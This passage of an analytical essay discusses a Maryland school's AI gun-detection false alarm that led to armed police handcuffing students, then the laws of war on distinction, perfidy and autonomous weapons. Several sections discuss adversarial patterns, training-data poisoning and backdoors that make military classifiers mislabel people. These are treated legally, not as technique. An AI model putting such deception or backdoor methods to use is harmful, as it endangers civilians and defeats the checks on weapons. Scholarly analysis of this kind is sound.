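Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the investigators found that the position and angle of Allen's hand and an object extending slightly beyond his fingers had triggered the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds. Officials said principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators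 could not verify this without attendance records.

The investigators also found that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. They recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and train school executives and police twice a year.

The inspector general found no racial bias because, according to the Banner, the software analyzes a moving object and does not use race. Allen's grandfather rejects the finding. The reason given does not rule out bias, since software that never uses race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be better evidence.

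The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their allegations. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them, summarises the complaint. The students allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake and forwarded the alert, and that the principal sent a screenshot of it to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. According to the complaint, as recounted in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the teenagers, then handcuffed and searched all four.

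The students also claim in their complaint that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Matthews reports that Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review.

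Nobody at Kenwood was in disguise, so the case is not evidence about mimicry. It shows that a single alert can lead to actions that do very different amounts of harm when they are unnecessary. If a missed gun does 9,000 units of harm, an unnecessary look at a video does 1 and an unnecessary armed response does 1,000, then the threshold for looking at the video is about 0.01% and the threshold for sending armed police is 10%. At Kenwood, an alert that was good enough to justify looking at the video led to an armed response.

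The cancellation should also have lowered the probability that there was a gun. Suppose the 90% was accurate, and that reviewers cancel 99% of harmless alerts and 1% of alerts about real guns. The odds of a gun then fall from 9 to 1 before the review to 1 to 11 after it, or a probability of about 8%. But 90% was probably far too high, since fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the county's schools required a call to the police. Starting from 1%, the probability after a cancellation is about 0.01%.

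The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. These measures would probably help more than extra training, because a dispatcher who saw the cancellation could have stopped the response even after the principal missed it. The group also argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search.

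### The duty to verify and the benefit of the doubt

In war, the question is whether a label can justify an attack. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The philosopher Nathan Wood sets them out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026). The principle of distinction requires combatants to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. Article 50 requires them to presume a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

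These articles set no percentage, so 95.2% has no legal standing. The cost rule also treats the probability as fixed, whereas article 57 requires an attacker to reduce the uncertainty where feasible. If a drone operator had a score of 96% but could resolve the remaining doubt by watching for another minute, the operator would have to do so.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, and irregular fighters who cannot do so must at least carry their weapons openly. Wood concludes that where fighters and civilians look alike, distinction often means holding fire until somebody acts violently. Seeing a gun may not be enough to justify firing, because civilians in such places sometimes need to carry guns too. A lookout, or someone who directs mortar fire by phone, is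 also taking part but is hard to recognise. A cautious targeting program would treat both as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. This approach avoids false alarms at the risk of missing threats, and it protects a disguised fighter until he attacks.

The protocol also forbids attacks on people who should be recognised as having surrendered or as too badly wounded to defend themselves. What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available at the time. An infantryman in a trench can hear a wounded man scream, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot. By the same standard, a commander who knows that a classifier's scores are unreliable in snow would struggle to justify relying on them in a snowstorm.

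### Perfidy

Because soldiers must spare civilians and medics, fighters have a reason to imitate them. The law prohibits perfidy, which the ICRC defines as inviting an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. The ICRC's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, and misusing the red cross emblem. Ordinary ruses such as camouflage and false radio messages remain lawful.

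*The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* says that customary law prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, in both civil wars and wars between states. Lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition covers capture, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Killing or wounding by perfidy is a war crime. The Case Matrix Network, which collects material on proving such crimes, cites a 1972 judgment in which Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

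If a fighter in a medic's coat gets past a human guard and then shoots the guard, that is a clear case of perfidy. If he uses the coat only to avoid being shot, he commits what Kwik calls "simple perfidy". Both deceptions undermine the protection of real medics by giving guards a reason to distrust the next person in a medic's coat.

### When deceiving a machine is an attack

If a deceived machine hurts somebody, it may be unclear who is responsible. Kwik gives an invented example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). One army hands out figurines at a village market, patterned like the plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The other army's automated guns mistake the figurines for rifles and shoot the villagers carrying them. The second army could blame the deception, and the first could reply that the guns weren't its own.

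In law, an attack is an act of violence. Handing out a figurine is not violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly count an act as an attack if its effects are violent. Kwik proposes that deceiving a machine is an attack if the deceiver intends violence or can foresee it. The deceiver must then, like any attacker, choose a lawful target, take precautions, and call off the operation if it would cause excessive harm to civilians. The table shows how this applies to five aims.

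| What the deceiver wants | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|
| The machine fires on its owner's forces | Yes |
| The machine fires on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The machine wastes its fire, no matter on what | Yes, if the deceiver can foresee that it will hit people or property |
| The machine spares the deceiver's own fighters | Usually not, though a broad reading could include serious cases |
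| The machine becomes less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

Most of the disguises that matter at a checkpoint belong in the fourth row. They make the machine less likely to use force, so even if they counted as attacks, the deceiver would have to take few precautions for civilians.

Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who corrupts a classifier's training data may not know when or where its owner will use it, so any later harm may be too remote for the corruption to count as an attack. A backdoor is a hidden response, planted during training, that a chosen sign triggers later. It gives the deceiver much more control over what happens, so it is the method most likely to count as an attack.

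Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, someone who interferes with a weapon and merely foresees that it will fire indiscriminately does not take over the attacker's duties. Kwik would transfer those duties to the person who interferes, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect a computed pattern before it takes effect. The owner must still monitor the weapon and make it as reliable as possible.

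The framework depends on what the deceiver knew and wanted, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring both from the technique, since someone who builds a precise backdoor almost certainly wanted the result. But often only the weapon's owner has the records needed to show which technique the deceiver used, and the owner has an interest in the answer.

### Whether a machine's trust can be betrayed

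Perfidy requires betraying the adversary's confidence, and lawyers have not settled whether deceiving only a machine can do that. One view is that the machine carries out its owner's will, so deceiving it deceives the owner. Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be deceived, because a machine just executes its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger when an operator sees the false label and calls off a strike.

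Kwik's view fits the wording of the rule, but it has an awkward result when a machine replaces a human guard. Suppose a fighter in a medic's coat walks past an automatic gun at the barrier and kills a soldier inside who never saw him. The fighter has exploited the protection of medics just as he would have with a human guard, but it is uncertain whether he has committed perfidy. The harm to real medics is also the same, because the army will trust their coats less afterwards. If the coat carries a red cross, the separate ban on misusing the emblem gives real medics some protection. But a computed pattern that makes a machine output "Red Cross staff" may contain no red cross, and Kwik leaves open whether using it counts as misuse.

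The deceiver's intent can also be hard to prove. Someone who wears a patterned patch may know only that the weapon does not fire, not whether the classifier labelled them "civilian" or failed to detect them. Intent to abuse protected status is easier to show if the wearer chose the label. A claim of ignorance would be weak if the classifier was known to have only two labels, since anyone trying to avoid "threatening" must be aiming for "protected". Someone in a medic's coat could hardly claim ignorance either.

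Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a machine detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around a military base, so that an attack seems likely to cause excessive harm. This resembles the crime of using human shields, but his first instinct is that it is not the same crime, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

### Whether autonomous weapons can distinguish

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch and other critics, whose arguments Wood summarises, say these weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They argue that machines miss the subtle cues that separate a civilian from a fighter and cannot recognise an intention to surrender. Some add that the weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully.

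Wood replies that the principle of distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. A bomb cannot tell civilians from fighters, but dropping one on a military target is lawful if the attacker takes precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Many autonomous weapons attack only tanks, missiles or radar stations, which are easier to recognise than fighters. The law requires a person who surrenders to express that intention clearly, for example by laying down a weapon and raising their hands, and a machine can recognise those actions without having to infer what the person is thinking.

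Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five civilians, perhaps because it took a cleaner's mop for a rifle. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would be obliged to use the drone because it kills fewer civilians. Critics could object that the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anybody, and that the attacker is the person who launched it, whose target is the command centre.

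The argument is persuasive for the command centre, because the building is a lawful target whoever is inside. At a checkpoint there is no such building, so each person is a separate possible target, and the presumption of civilian status applies to each one. Comparison with a bomb could not excuse a weapon that was expected to misclassify three mops as rifles there, because bombing the queue would also be unlawful.

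Wood's argument also depends on commanders being able to predict a weapon's mistakes. He accepts that some weapons will be unsuitable for some places, and that less predictable ones will have fewer lawful uses. An adversary can deliberately make the mistakes harder to predict. If patterned handbags make a classifier label civilians as armed, a weapon that was lawful to use last week may be unlawful to use today, and its owner may find out only after it has fired. If fighters wore medics' coats, the weapon would spare them. Sparing them would break no rule protecting civilians, but a legal danger would arise if commanders who had lost soldiers to disguised fighters then lowered the threshold for firing on people dressed as medics.
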